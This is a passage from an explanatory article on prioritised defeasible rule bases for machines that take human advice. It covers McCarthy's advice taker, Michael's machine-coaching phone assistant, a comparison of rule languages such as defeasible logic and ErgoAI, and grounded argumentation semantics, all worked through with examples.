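# Rule bases with exceptions and priorities as a way for machines to take and contest human advice

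## What a prioritised rule base is and why it suits advice

A prioritised rule base stores what a machine should conclude or do as a finite set of if-then rules, along with a record of which rule takes priority when two conflict. For example, one rule could be "if nobody is home, keep the heating off" and another "if frost is forecast, turn the heating on". Neither rule has to mention the other, because when frost is forecast and the house is empty, the priority between them determines whether the heating comes on.

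Researchers in artificial intelligence have long been interested in this arrangement because it lets people advise a machine without being programmers. A person can read the rules behind a decision, object to one and supply a better one, and the machine can report that the new rule conflicts with something it already holds. Researchers have had this goal for nearly as long as the field has existed.

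### McCarthy's advice taker

The American computer scientist John McCarthy described a program he called the advice taker at a symposium in England in November 1958 (*Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy 1958). People would improve its behaviour by telling it about its surroundings or what they wanted from it. They would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked or what it had already been told.

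McCarthy was drawing a contrast with Samuel's checkers program, then a leading example of machine learning. The program adjusted the weights it gave to various features of a position and avoided positions from which it had lost. It could change only in ways its programmer had foreseen. No existing scheme could have discovered an abstract principle of play. McCarthy thought this was because, when a machine stores its behaviour as low-level code or as a network of artificial nerve cells, a small and interesting change in behaviour rarely corresponds to a small change in what the machine stores. He concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it for itself.

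The advice taker would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language. A routine would write down the immediate consequences of a list of premises, and whenever one was a command, the program would carry it out and start again. In McCarthy's example, he is sitting at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to be at the airport. Sixteen premises cover where things are, where one can walk, where one can drive, and how one action can follow another. From these the program derives that he can walk to the car and then drive, and it issues the command to walk. Only his present position and his wish to be at the airport are specific to the occasion. McCarthy argued that any machine that could find its way around would already have the other premises in memory.

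He also compared statements with commands as ways of instructing a machine. Commands run faster and don't rely on information already in the machine. Statements build on that information, and their order matters much less, so the instructor can add an afterthought without working out where it belongs.

Very few people tried to build the advice taker. McCarthy recalled in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) that the main attempt in the years after he proposed it was a 1964 Harvard dissertation, and that he had held back because he first wanted to learn how to express common-sense knowledge in logic. This turned out to be hard, in large part because of exceptions.

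### Birds, penguins and exceptions

Suppose somebody tells a machine that birds can fly. Penguins and dead birds cannot. A rule cannot list all its exceptions because, as McCarthy pointed out, a critic can always think of another, such as a bird with its feet encased in concrete.

In classical logic, adding information never removes a conclusion, so a machine that has inferred that Tweety flies must keep that conclusion even after it learns that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic also allows every statement to be derived from a set of statements that contains a contradiction. From the late 1970s, logicians developed alternatives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes as formal models of reasoning in which a reasoner may retract a conclusion when more information arrives.

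Three rules illustrate most of the vocabulary: penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly. The first is a strict rule, meaning that it has no exceptions. The other two are defeasible, meaning that their conclusions hold unless a contrary fact or rule defeats them. The context is the set of facts that the machine takes as given in one situation. If the context contains only the fact that Tweety is a bird, the machine concludes that Tweety flies.

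If we now add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the machine can build two arguments, where an argument is a minimal chain of facts and rules that leads to a conclusion. One goes from penguin to bird to flying, and the other goes directly from penguin to not flying. The two flying rules conflict because their conclusions cannot both be true. If the rule base gives the penguin rule priority over the bird rule, the machine concludes that Tweety does not fly. It still treats Tweety as a bird, and the bird rule is unchanged and still applies to other birds, such as sparrows.

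The penguin rule has priority over the bird rule because it is more specific, since every penguin is a bird but not every bird is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other grounds for priority. One rule may come from a more reliable source. In law, a higher-ranking statute prevails over a lower one, and a later statute over an earlier one. Giving priority to the later rule is attractive for a machine that takes corrections, since a correction always arrives after the rule it corrects. When a rule conflicts with a plain fact, the fact prevails without needing a priority.

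Sometimes two rules conflict and no priority decides between them. The textbook case is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. A bold reasoner treats either conclusion as permissible, whereas a sceptical one abstains, drawing neither. A sceptical reasoner also abstains when it has no rule that bears on the question. Both kinds of abstention are useful to somebody giving advice, because they show where a rule or a priority is missing.

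### An assistant that handles phone calls

Sixty years after the advice taker, Loizos Michael, a computer scientist at the Open University of Cyprus, returned to the idea using rules and priorities. In *Machine Coaching* (2019), he proposed that a person should teach a machine by answering its stated reasons with counterarguments, which then become rules. His running example is a mobile phone assistant. It reads the user's location, calendar and contacts, and the date and time, and it can silence the phone, decline a call or send a text message. Its developers install six rules before anyone uses it, and the user's advice later adds two more.

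| Rule | If | Then | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | the day is Monday to Friday | it is not a day off | installed |
| r2 | the time is between 9am and 5pm, and it is not a day off | the user is at work | installed |
| r3 | the time is between midnight and 6am | the assistant may not interrupt | installed |
| r4 | the user is at work and in a meeting | the assistant may not interrupt | installed |
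| r5 | the user is at work | set the ringing volume low but audible | installed |
| r6 | the assistant may not interrupt, and a call comes in | disable ringing | installed |
| r7 | a call comes in from number S, the user's spouse | the assistant may interrupt | advice; has priority over r3 and r4 |
| r8 | the user is abroad and on a work trip | the user is at work | advice |

No two of the installed rules contradict each other, so the assistant starts without any priorities. On a Tuesday at 11:30am the user is in a meeting and number S calls. The assistant concludes from r1 that it is not a day off, from r2 that the user is at work, and from r4 that it may not interrupt, so it disables ringing under r6. When the user later asks why, the assistant cites the day, the time and the meeting, and names r1, r2 and r4 as the rules that led it to conclude that it may not interrupt. The user replies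 that it may interrupt when the spouse calls. The assistant identifies the spouse's number, adds r7, and gives r7 priority over the two rules that r7 contradicts.

If the same call came again, r4 and r7 would both apply and r7 would win. The condition of r6 would then fail, so the phone would ring. It would ring quietly, without anyone having to specify that, because the user is still at work and r5 still applies. The priority over r3 also means that the spouse can now wake the user at three in the morning. The user's sentence covers that case, though the complaint was about a meeting.

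In Michael's other episode, the assistant abstains from a conclusion. The user is abroad on a work trip on a Saturday when the phone rings at full volume in front of annoyed colleagues. The user asks why the volume was not lower, and the assistant replies that it could not conclude that the user was at work. Rule r1 does not apply on a Saturday, so r2 lacks one of its conditions. The user says that being abroad on a work trip counts as being at work, and the assistant adds this as r8, which contradicts nothing. From then on, r5 lowers the volume on such trips. The new rule also has an effect the user did not ask for, because r4 and r6 now silence the phone altogether if the calendar shows a meeting. The assistant combines a new statement with everything it already held, as McCarthy wanted his program to do.

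### Watching the user and being told

Michael compares the r7 example with a machine that learns only by watching. Suppose the user keeps accepting calls from number S even though the assistant has disabled ringing. After enough of these calls, a learning algorithm may rewrite r6 so that it disables ringing only when the call is *not* from number S. This improves the assistant's behaviour, but the algorithm needed repeated evidence to single out the caller's number from everything else true of those calls, and every further exception of this kind would lengthen r6 until the user could no longer read it.

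The algorithm may also change the wrong rule. If the user is travelling overseas and the spouse often calls between midnight and 6am, when nobody else does, the record fits two explanations equally well. This caller may be special, or the user may not mind calls at night. The algorithm would have as much reason to delete r3 as to revise r6, and without r3 anybody could ring the phone at three in the morning. More calls of the same sort would not show which explanation is right, but the user could say which in a single sentence.

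The property that r7 exploits is called elaboration tolerance. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) defines a notation as elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify the facts in it when circumstances change. The simplest modification is to add a sentence. McCarthy tested notations on the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Textbooks usually describe each stage by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. This makes the puzzle easy to solve, but the three numbers can't represent a new fact, such as that the boat needs oars. Even in a richer notation, McCarthy had to resort to what he called "education by brain surgery" to let one missionary walk on water. He had to know exactly how the formula limiting the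 boat to two people was written, and then change it.

Patching r6 is surgery in the same sense, whereas adding r7 leaves the six installed rules unchanged. The exception in r7 can also apply to rules added later. Suppose the user adds a rule that switches off vibration whenever the assistant may not interrupt. With the patched r6, the spouse's call would ring but not vibrate, and somebody would have to write the exception again for the new rule. With r7, they would not have to, because r7 changes the conclusion that both rules depend on.

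The comparison is a thought experiment with a weak baseline, a learner that never asks questions or receives reasons. The survey *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes an intermediate case, in which learners receive an argument for the label with each labelled example, such as "black bean because small bean". It reports that such arguments greatly improve learning in several domains. Other methods therefore also benefit from reasons, but in machine coaching the person gives them in response to what the machine currently holds instead of in advance. Markos, Thoma and Michael (2022) argue that this kind of advice makes learning more efficient for only marginally more effort, but they note that what the machine learns is specific to its coach.

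### What the approach promises, and for which tasks

Michael's 2019 position paper leaves three claims for others to test: that the system can give its real reasons, that people can correct it with little effort, and that people can follow it.

The design supports the promise about reasons because the rules the assistant cites for silencing the phone are the ones it used to make that decision. Many other methods produce explanations after the fact for a model that nobody can read. In seminar slides titled *Acceptable Explanations through Machine Coaching*, Michael (2019) imagined an image classifier whose training pictures happen to show dogs with black fur, on grass, with their heads turned to the right. Asked why a picture shows a dog, it might cite the fur and the grass, which helps no one. Michael later argued in the magazine ERCIM News that after-the-fact explanations can reveal the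 concepts a model has learned but do nothing to bring them closer to human ones. With rules, a person can reject the reason for a decision even when the decision was right.

Correction seems to take little effort because the user in the example speaks once, after one mistake, and the assistant does the rest. Michael supports this with a mathematical guarantee for an idealised version of the dialogue and with work by the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who found people lazy when they produce arguments alone but demanding when they judge somebody else's. Neither measures how much effort coaching takes for a real user. Michael described the light burden on the user as a hypothesis and proposed a study to measure it using questionnaires, reaction times, eye movements or heart rate.

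The promise that people can follow the system had the least support in 2019. Michael cited evidence that people can consciously express the knowledge they reason with as rules, but he conceded that his paper dealt more with the machine's understanding of the human than the reverse. A person can easily keep eight rules in mind, but that is little evidence that they could do the same with eight hundred.

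Michael wrote that coaching is no "silver bullet". It should be useful for gathering knowledge where preferences differ a good deal between users, tasks are repetitive and everyday, users can put their explanations into words, and a mistaken action does no critical harm. Phone calls meet all four conditions. The limit on harm is needed because advice can be wrong, and the user often discovers this only when the assistant next makes a mistake. For critical work such as medicine, Michael would have the machine offer a conclusion with its argument and leave the decision in each case to a person. The requirement that users can explain themselves in words excludes a good deal of expert skill. McCarthy remarked that even a mathematician or a stockbroker, whose work consists entirely of symbols, cannot verbalise everything that goes into it.

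Teaching a machine knowledge that most people share is also a poor use of a coach's time. Michael would rather have machines learn rules like r1 from large bodies of text and let users repair the rules where they fail, as r1 does in countries where Sunday is a working day. He expected these repairs to replace the bias in the data with one closer to the user's own preferences and beliefs, not to remove bias altogether.

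## Choosing the rule language

The phone assistant's rules appear above in English, but a program needs them in a formal language. The language's designer must decide what kinds of rule a person may state, such as rules that allow no exceptions or rules that refer to any colleague rather than a named one. Most of these options let users say more, but also give them more to understand.

The options include Michael's language, which he designed for coaching, and defeasible logic, which researchers often use to model legal reasoning. Two others are Defeasible Logic Programming, which combines logic programming with argumentation, and ErgoAI, an open-source system with commercial uses such as financial compliance and tax accounting.

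### Michael's language and Prudens

Michael starts from atoms, which are simple statements such as "at work", and builds up from there:

- A *literal* is an atom or its negation. Two literals conflict if one is an atom and the other is the negation of the same atom.
- A *context* is a collection of literals, no two of which conflict.
- A *rule* has the form φ ⇝ τ. The body φ is a finite list of literals that must all hold, and the head τ is a single literal.
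- Two rules conflict if their heads conflict.
- A *knowledge base* is a pair κ = ⟨ρ, ≻⟩, where ρ is a finite collection of rules and ≻ is a priority relation over pairs of conflicting rules. This is what the present text calls a rule base.

After the user's two corrections, the assistant's ρ contains r1 to r8, and ≻ contains two pairs, which put r7 above r3 and r4. The language has no word for "or", so alternative conditions go in separate rules with the same conclusion. Rules r3 and r4 both conclude that the assistant may not interrupt, so either condition is enough.

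Michael kept the rule language simple to make it readable, and he noted that it would not be enough for reasoning about time and causes. He did not claim that it was the only way to formalise coaching.

*Prudens* (Markos and Michael, 2022) presents an argumentation-based language for cognitive assistants, and Michael's laboratory provides software for coaching with it. The language gives the abstract definitions a form that a person can type and a program can run. *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches* (Markos, Thoma and Michael, 2022) shows the syntax of such rules. Each rule consists of a name, two colons, a body with commas between the literals, the word "implies" and a head, and a minus sign stands for negation.

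### Should some rules be strict?

Every rule in Michael's language is defeasible, and only the context is beyond dispute. The other three languages also have strict rules.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, define a theory in defeasible logic as a triple D = (F, R, >). F is a finite set of facts without contradictions, R is a finite set of rules, and > is the superiority relation, which is their name for the priority relation. They write a strict rule with a single arrow and a defeasible rule with a double one:

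```
cat(X) → mammal(X)        every cat is a mammal
cat(X) ⇒ eatBirds(X)      cats typically eat birds
```

The logic has two kinds of conclusion. A conclusion is definite if it follows from facts and strict rules alone, and no defeasible rule can overturn it. Other conclusions are defeasible, even when the last step uses a strict rule, because a conclusion is no more certain than its premises. For example, the rule that cats are mammals is strict, but a machine that has only presumed something is a cat can only presume that it is a mammal.

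Strict rules suit definitions and guarantees. A phone manufacturer might want a rule that official emergency alerts always sound, whatever the user later says about meetings. The manufacturer cannot write such a rule in Michael's language, because later advice can override any rule.

The drawback is that strict rules can contradict each other or the facts, and no priority can resolve the contradiction. If the developers had made r1 strict, Monday to Friday could never be a day off. The first public holiday on a weekday would then cause a contradiction, because the calendar would list it as a day off and r1 would imply that it wasn't. When r1 is defeasible, the calendar entry overrides it. *Defeasible Logic Programming*, by García and Simari, avoids the problem by requiring a program's facts and strict rules to be free of contradiction. In extended logic programming, an earlier language, every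 statement can be derived from a single contradiction, as in classical logic. A system that accepts strict advice therefore has to check it against all other strict rules and facts, including facts it receives later.

People giving advice also tend to leave out exceptions. Someone who says "don't interrupt me in meetings" probably hasn't considered a call from the hospital. It therefore seems safer to store users' advice as defeasible rules and reserve strict rules for developers.

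### Rules that only block a conclusion

Sometimes a person knows that a conclusion is doubtful without knowing that it is false. Defeasible logic has a type of rule for this, the defeater, which can prevent a conclusion but never establish one. Governatori and colleagues give the example "if a cat has just fed itself, then it might not eat birds".

Suppose the user tells the phone assistant, "If I have a dentist's appointment that day, don't assume I'm at work." Normally, the assistant uses rule r2 to conclude from the time and the weekday that the user is at work. As a defeater, the new advice blocks r2, so the assistant draws no conclusion about whether the user is at work. As an ordinary rule with priority over r2, it would make the assistant conclude that the user is *not* at work. Rule r5 stops lowering the volume in both cases. But if the user had another rule, such as "when I'm not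 at work, decline calls from clients", only the ordinary rule would trigger it.

Michael's language has no defeaters, though two conflicting rules with no priority between them have nearly the same effect. If the dentist rule concluded "not at work" and neither it nor r2 had priority, the assistant would abstain whenever both applied. But on a Saturday, when r2 does not apply, the assistant would conclude "not at work" from the dentist rule. Machine coaching also gives a new rule priority over the rules it contradicts, so the user would need some way to withhold that priority.

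Other systems let the author block a particular rule. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for exploring arguments in which each defeasible rule has a name, and another rule can block it by concluding the negation of that name. The main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a legal dispute over a baseball. One rule allows the conclusion that Popov had full control of the ball because he testified that he did. A second rule blocks the first because his testimony was inconsistent and so does not stand on its own. This leaves open whether Popov had control, and another rule could still establish it from different evidence. A defeater would block every rule for that conclusion unless a superior rule overcame it.

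ErgoAI offers something similar for groups of rules. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (Kifer and Swift, 2026) gives an example in which, when there is no pandemic, one `\cancel` statement switches off all the rules about how potent people think a virus is.

People often object to a reason without having a better answer, so it is natural for them to want a correction that only blocks a conclusion. But they then have to distinguish "this is false" from "don't conclude this", and everyday speech often blurs the two.

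### One step or several

In the simplest rule bases, no rule uses another rule's conclusion. Markos and colleagues adopt this restriction for experiments in which algorithms take the place of human coaches. All their rules conclude either `output` or `-output`, so every argument consists of one rule:

```
R1 :: a implies output
R2 :: a, b implies -output
R3 :: a, c implies -output
```

The rules increase in priority from top to bottom. A reader can find the single line that gives the reason for any decision by starting at the bottom and stopping at the first rule whose conditions hold.

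The phone assistant would lose a lot under this restriction. At present r6 builds on r4, which builds on r1 and r2. Without chains, each action rule has to spell out its conditions in terms of what the phone can observe:

- If it is Monday to Friday, between 9am and 5pm, and the user is in a meeting, and a call comes in, disable ringing.
- If it is between midnight and 6am, and a call comes in, disable ringing.
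- If it is Monday to Friday, between 9am and 5pm, set the volume low.

In a one-step language, the user's remark about being abroad on a work trip would need two rules instead of one, the first for lowering the volume and the second for silencing calls during meetings. It would also have to be restated for every later rule that depended on being at work. The user naturally gives advice in terms like "at work" and "may interrupt", but no rule in such a language can have these as its conclusion.

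Chains make it harder to foresee the effect of a change, as when r8 silenced the phone in meetings abroad. They also make the reasons for a decision longer and complicate the computation. One-step rules may well be enough for a policy with a single yes-or-no decision, but a personal assistant that takes several kinds of action needs chains.

### Plain statements or variables

Michael's language is propositional, meaning its atoms are whole statements with no internal parts. Rule r7 mentions only the number S. If the user also wants calls from a parent and two children to get through, the assistant needs three more rules.

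A variable allows one rule to cover them all:

```
call(X), family(X) ⇒ mayInterrupt
```

Governatori and colleagues treat a rule like this as shorthand for the finite set of rules made by replacing X with each available name. García and Simari use variables the same way but also allow infinitely many rules. The logic therefore remains propositional, but the list of rules can grow long. With 200 contacts, a rule about one caller stands for 200 rules, and a rule about a caller and another person in the meeting stands for 40,000.

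ErgoAI does not need to write out the instances, and it accepts more elaborate terms, such as "the manager of X". These terms can cause a problem in rules such as "X may interrupt if the manager of X may interrupt". To decide whether Anna may interrupt, the system has to check her manager, then her manager's manager, and so on. Kifer and Swift show that a rule of this form sends ErgoAI's default method into an endless series of queries. Developers can limit the size of the queries. They can also limit the size of the answers, and the system then marks anything beyond that limit as undefined.

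The risk for the user is that a general rule covers people they weren't thinking of. For example, "my family can always reach me" may let through a cousin who calls at 2am. The user can easily correct this with an exception, but only after noticing the mistake. A language without variables forces users to repeat themselves, but each rule does only what it appears to do.

### Two meanings of "not"

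"It is not a day off" may mean either that the system has established that the user is working that day or only that nothing indicates a day off. Logicians call the first explicit or strong negation and the second default negation.

Michael's language has only explicit negation, and the phone example depends on it. On the Saturday work trip, r2 failed because no rule had established "not a day off". None of the installed rules identifies Saturday as a day off, so if the "not" in r2 were default negation, the assistant would conclude every Saturday morning that the user was at work, unless the calendar marked it as a day off.

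The same choice affects r6, which disables ringing if the assistant may not interrupt. In cases nobody has thought about, where no rule permits or forbids interruption, calls ring if r6 uses explicit negation and stay silent if it uses default negation.

The difference disappears for observed facts when the context is complete, meaning that every statement the system might observe is either true or false in it. Markos and colleagues assume this in their experiments. A phone's context is rarely complete, because a calendar with no entry doesn't prove that the user is free.

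The core language of Defeasible Logic Programming has explicit negation, and an extension adds default negation. ErgoAI has both built in and writes them `\neg` and `\naf`. Having both is useful to an expert, who might use default negation in a security rule that refuses access to anyone not known to be an employee. But a user who reads both as "not" will sometimes misread a rule.

Default negation is also an old way to write exceptions, as in "birds fly if they are not known to be penguins." The objection to patching r6 applies here too, and García and Simari add that changing the "not known" check in one rule can force changes to other rules.

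ErgoAI implements defeasible rules with default negation, but hides this from the person writing them. It adds a condition to the body of each defeasible rule that amounts to "and this rule is not known to be defeated". A separate set of rules, which Kifer and Swift call an argumentation theory, determines when a rule counts as defeated, so the person writing a rule never has to list its exceptions.

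### Conflicts that somebody has to declare

When the assistant disabled ringing during the Tuesday meeting, it also concluded from r5 that it should set the ringing volume low but audible. The two instructions seem incompatible, but neither negates the other, so r5 and r6 do not conflict under Michael's definition. The assistant therefore accepts both conclusions, and the priority relation cannot rank the two rules because it covers only conflicting ones.

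This may do no harm. On many phones, the volume can be set low while the ringer is off, and the phone stays silent. But if setting the volume switches the ringer back on, the phone would ring in the meeting. Whether r5 and r6 conflict therefore depends on the phone, and somebody who knows the phone has to specify whether they do.

One could add two rules: if the volume is low but audible, the phone makes a sound, and if ringing is disabled, it makes no sound. In Michael's language, the assistant then abstains on whether the phone makes a sound but still issues both instructions, because no rule directly contradicts either of them. García and Simari discuss a program with exactly this structure and report that several approaches accept such conclusions. In Defeasible Logic Programming, if the two added rules are strict, the system detects that the instructions lead to a contradiction and answers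 "undecided" for both.

Michael's language allows a more direct repair, which is to add the rule "if ringing is disabled, do not set the volume low" and give it priority over r5. The new rule's conclusion is the opposite of r5's, so the priority works as usual.

In ErgoAI, the author can declare the conflict itself. Each rule has a tag, and two statements refer to the tags:

```
\opposes(r5, volume_low, r6, ringing_disabled).
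\overrides(r6, r5).
```

The second line matters as much as the first because, under ErgoAI's default argumentation theory, two opposing rules both fail if neither overrides the other. With only the first line, the assistant would neither lower the volume nor disable ringing, and the phone would ring at its previous volume. Declaring a conflict without a priority could therefore be worse than not declaring it.

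Kifer and Swift warn about this effect with another example. Suppose nobody in a database should be both a politician and a journalist. If the author declares the two occupations opposed, a person listed under both may end up with no occupation. Kifer and Swift recommend an integrity constraint instead, a check that the system runs after each change to the data. If the check finds a violation, the system can issue a warning, reverse the change or call a routine to deal with it. An integrity constraint suits mistakes in the data, whereas `\opposes` suits cases like r5 and r6, in which both rules are reasonable and one should give way.

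Someone writing rules in ErgoAI can also replace the argumentation theory. The system comes with about a dozen, and different parts of one program can use different ones. Suppose a program contains a statement and its negation, both defeasible, with no priority between them. Under the default theory, GCLP, both come out false, while under RefuteCLP, an alternative that users suggested, both come out true and the rule writer can treat the pair as a contradiction confined to one place. Some other theories handle conflicts among three or more rules whose conclusions are compatible in pairs but not all together.

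This flexibility is valuable to specialists who want to compare methods, but it would suit phone owners poorly because the same rules and priorities could produce different behaviour depending on a setting outside them. An assistant should probably have one fixed theory that its developers have chosen.

### The same exception in three notations

Rule r4 and its exception r7 show how the languages differ on the page. In the notation that Markos and colleagues use, with the stronger rule below the weaker one, they are:

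```
R4 :: at_work, in_meeting implies -may_interrupt
R7 :: call, number_s implies may_interrupt
```

In defeasible logic, the priority has a line of its own:

```
r4:  atWork, inMeeting ⇒ ¬mayInterrupt
r7:  call, numberS ⇒ mayInterrupt
r7 > r4
```

In ErgoAI, the conclusion comes first and the tag in braces makes the rule defeasible:

```
:- use_argumentation_theory.
@{r4} \neg may_interrupt :- at_work, in_meeting.
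@{r7} may_interrupt :- call, number_s.
\overrides(r7, r4).
```

A non-programmer could probably guess the meaning of the first version, because it follows the order of an English sentence, but the guess might be wrong in two places. "Implies" suggests a rule without exceptions, and nothing in the text indicates that the lower line takes priority. Defeasible logic makes the priority visible, but only the shape of an arrow distinguishes a strict rule from a defeasible one. The ErgoAI version looks most like computer code. It has the clearest word for priority, "overrides", but if the author forgets the tag on r4, the rule becomes strict and the spouse's call may never get through.

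Markos and colleagues acknowledge that most people are not fluent in formal logic and would find it hard to exchange explanations in this kind of notation. Bowers and colleagues deal with this by showing each rule in symbols and in English side by side. Their tool produces the English from templates and a glossary, and marks strict rules with "necessarily" and defeasible ones with "normally". In that style, r4 would read "IF the user is at work AND the user is in a meeting THEN NORMALLY the assistant may not interrupt". The word "normally" shows that exceptions may exist, which neither "implies" nor an arrow does. A separate tab lists the pairs of defeasible rules that contradict each other, and the user can choose which rule in each pair to prefer.

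The glossary also has an entry for a statement's negation where the plain wording would be awkward. In the baseball case, the negation of "Hayashi does not have to return the baseball" appears as "Hayashi has to return the baseball". Two statements that look independent in English can therefore share one atom, so the system detects the conflict without anyone having to declare it.

If users can read rules in this form, the formal notation matters less to them than what the language can express. The phone assistant example requires chains and explicit negation, and the assistant's developers should declare the few conflicts that depend on the device. Blocking rules and variables would be useful additions once users ask for them.

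| Choice | Michael's language | Defeasible logic | Defeasible Logic Programming | ErgoAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | no; only the context is beyond dispute | yes | yes; they and the facts must be free of contradiction | yes; any rule without a tag |
| Rules that only block | no | yes, defeaters | no | yes, by cancelling rules |
| Chains of rules | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variables | no | shorthand for a finite set of rules | shorthand for a set of rules, possibly infinite | yes, without writing out the instances |
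| "Not known to be true" | no | no | as an extension | yes |
| What counts as a conflict | a statement and its negation | a statement and its negation | also contradictions that arise through strict rules | also whatever the author declares |
| Priorities between rules | between conflicting rules only | yes, the superiority relation | optional; the system can compare arguments without them | yes, and the author can change how defeat works |

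## Working out what the rules conclude

Once the rules are in a formal language, a program can work out what follows from them in a given context. In Michael's method, the program builds every argument that the facts and rules allow, identifies which arguments attack which, and accepts the ones that survive. His definitions are short enough to apply by hand to the phone example.

### Building the arguments

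The program starts from the facts in the context and applies the rules repeatedly. Whenever it has every literal in a rule's body, it adds the rule's head. An argument for a literal τ is a minimal set of facts and rules that leads to τ in this way, meaning that τ would no longer follow if any of them were missing. A fact on its own also counts as an argument. Every other argument contains exactly one rule with τ as its head, which Michael calls the crown rule.

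Take the spouse's call during the Tuesday meeting again, now with r7 in the rule base. Five facts in the context matter: the day is Monday to Friday, the time is between 9am and 5pm, the user is in a meeting, a call is coming in, and the caller is number S. Rules r3 and r8 don't apply, because it is not night and the user is not abroad. The other six rules produce six arguments, in addition to the five facts:

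| Argument | Facts | Rules (crown rule last) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | weekday | r1 | it is not a day off |
| A2 | weekday, 9am to 5pm | r1, r2 | the user is at work |
| A3 | weekday, 9am to 5pm, meeting | r1, r2, r4 | the assistant may not interrupt |
| A4 | weekday, 9am to 5pm | r1, r2, r5 | set the volume low |
| A5 | weekday, 9am to 5pm, meeting, call | r1, r2, r4, r6 | disable ringing |
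| A6 | call, number S | r7 | the assistant may interrupt |

At this stage the program ignores contradictions, so A3 and A6 can both be on the list.

### Which arguments attack which

An argument attacks another by contradicting a conclusion that one of the other's rules draws. Suppose the attacker has crown rule r and the other argument contains a rule s with the opposite head. The attack succeeds unless s has priority over r (s ≻ r), so two conflicting rules with no priority between them can attack each other. If the attacker is a plain fact, the attack always succeeds.

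The example has only two attacks. The conclusion of A6 contradicts the head of r4, and r4 does not have priority over r7, so A6 attacks A3 and A5, which both contain r4. A3 does not attack A6 in return because r7 has priority over r4. No rule contradicts "disable ringing", the final conclusion of A5, but A5 is still open to attack because it relies on r4 to reach that conclusion.

These definitions are one version of ASPIC+, a more general framework that Henry Prakken set out in 2010. The framework leaves several choices to the designer, and Michael makes four. In his rule language, the facts are beyond dispute and every rule is defeasible. Arguments attack each other by rebuttal, meaning that one contradicts a final or intermediate conclusion of the other. When the program compares an attacker with the rule under attack, it considers only the attacker's last rule, whereas some other systems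 use the weakest rule in the whole chain.

Treating facts as indisputable can cause trouble when one of them is wrong. Suppose a system records "in a meeting" as a fact because the calendar still lists a cancelled meeting. The user cannot correct this with a rule that concludes "not in a meeting", because facts always override rules. Developers can avoid this by recording only "the calendar shows a meeting" as a fact and adding a defeasible rule that concludes "in a meeting" from it. The user's later advice can then override that rule.

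### Accepting and rejecting in rounds

The program next sorts the arguments into a set called *in*, which it accepts, and a set called *out*, which it rejects. Both are empty at the start, and each round i updates them from the round before:

```
in(0)  = out(0) = ∅
in(i)  = the arguments not in out(i−1) that no argument
         outside out(i−1) attacks
out(i) = the arguments that some argument in in(i−1) attacks
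```

The program stops when neither set changes. The final *in* is the grounded model, and the assistant draws a conclusion if the grounded model contains an argument for it. For the spouse's call, the rounds are:

| Round | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | the five facts, A1, A2, A4, A6 | none |
| 2 | the same | A3, A5 |
| 3 | the same | the same |

In round 1 the program accepts every argument that no other argument attacks. In round 2 it rejects the two arguments that A6 attacks, and in round 3 nothing changes. The assistant concludes that it is not a day off, that the user is at work, that it may interrupt and that the volume should be low.

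"Disable ringing" is not accepted because its only argument, A5, depends on r4. No rule concludes that the phone should ring, but the assistant has no accepted reason to silence it. The phone therefore rings, and r5 keeps the ringing quiet.

The phone would ring even without the priority of r7 over r4. A3 and A6 would then attack each other, and A6 would still attack A5. The program would never accept or reject any of the three, so the assistant would abstain on whether it may interrupt. The phone would still ring because r6 applies only if the program concludes that the assistant may *not* interrupt. The priority would affect only rules that depend on "may interrupt", such as one that turns on vibration whenever the assistant may interrupt. If r4 had priority over r7 instead, A3 would defeat A6 and the phone would stay silent.

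Adding one more rule shows how the program can accept an argument even when another argument attacks it. Suppose the developers adopt the earlier repair for the clash between r5 and r6 by adding r9, "if ringing is disabled, do not set the volume low", with priority over r5. This creates a seventh argument, A7, which uses r1, r2, r4, r6 and r9 and attacks A4. The program can no longer accept A4 in round 1. But A6 attacks A7, because A7 contains r4, so the program rejects A7 in round 2. Every argument that attacks A4 is now in *out*, so the program accepts A4 in round 3. A6 has defended A4, and the phone again rings quietly.

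### Why Michael wants a single, cautious answer

The theory behind these rounds goes back to Phan Minh Dung's work in 1995 and includes other ways of deciding which arguments to accept. Sanjay Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* summarises the main ones. All of them require a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together defend every member against outside attack. Such a set is complete if it also contains every argument it defends.

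The grounded model is the smallest complete set. A complete set is preferred if no other complete set contains it, and stable if it attacks every argument outside it.

These definitions give different results when no priority settles a conflict. If r7 had no priority over r4 (and leaving r9 aside), there would be two preferred sets, both also stable. One would contain A6, and the other A3 and A5. A bold reasoner, which Modgil calls credulous, may use either set, while a sceptical one accepts only the arguments in both. Some collections of arguments have no stable set.

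Michael chooses the grounded model for two reasons: there is always exactly one, and a program can compute it efficiently. On the first point, he cites psychological research suggesting that people also settle on a single intended interpretation when they reason. Having one model is also practical for a phone, which must either ring or not. If there were two equally good sets of conclusions, somebody would have to specify how to choose between them.

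The grounded model leaves doubtful questions undecided, but this does not make the assistant's actions cautious. When the model leaves open whether the assistant may interrupt, the phone rings in the meeting. Developers who prefer silence in doubtful cases have to write the rules so that the phone rings only on a positive conclusion that the assistant may interrupt.

Modgil describes games that can check a single conclusion without going through the rounds for every argument. A proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, and the proponent must answer each attack with a counterattack. In the version of the example with r9, the proponent starts with A4, the opponent replies with A7, and the proponent answers with A6. Nothing attacks A6, so the opponent has no reply and A4 stands. The moves each side may make depend on whether the players are testing for the grounded model or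 one of the other sets.

### Storing rules instead of arguments

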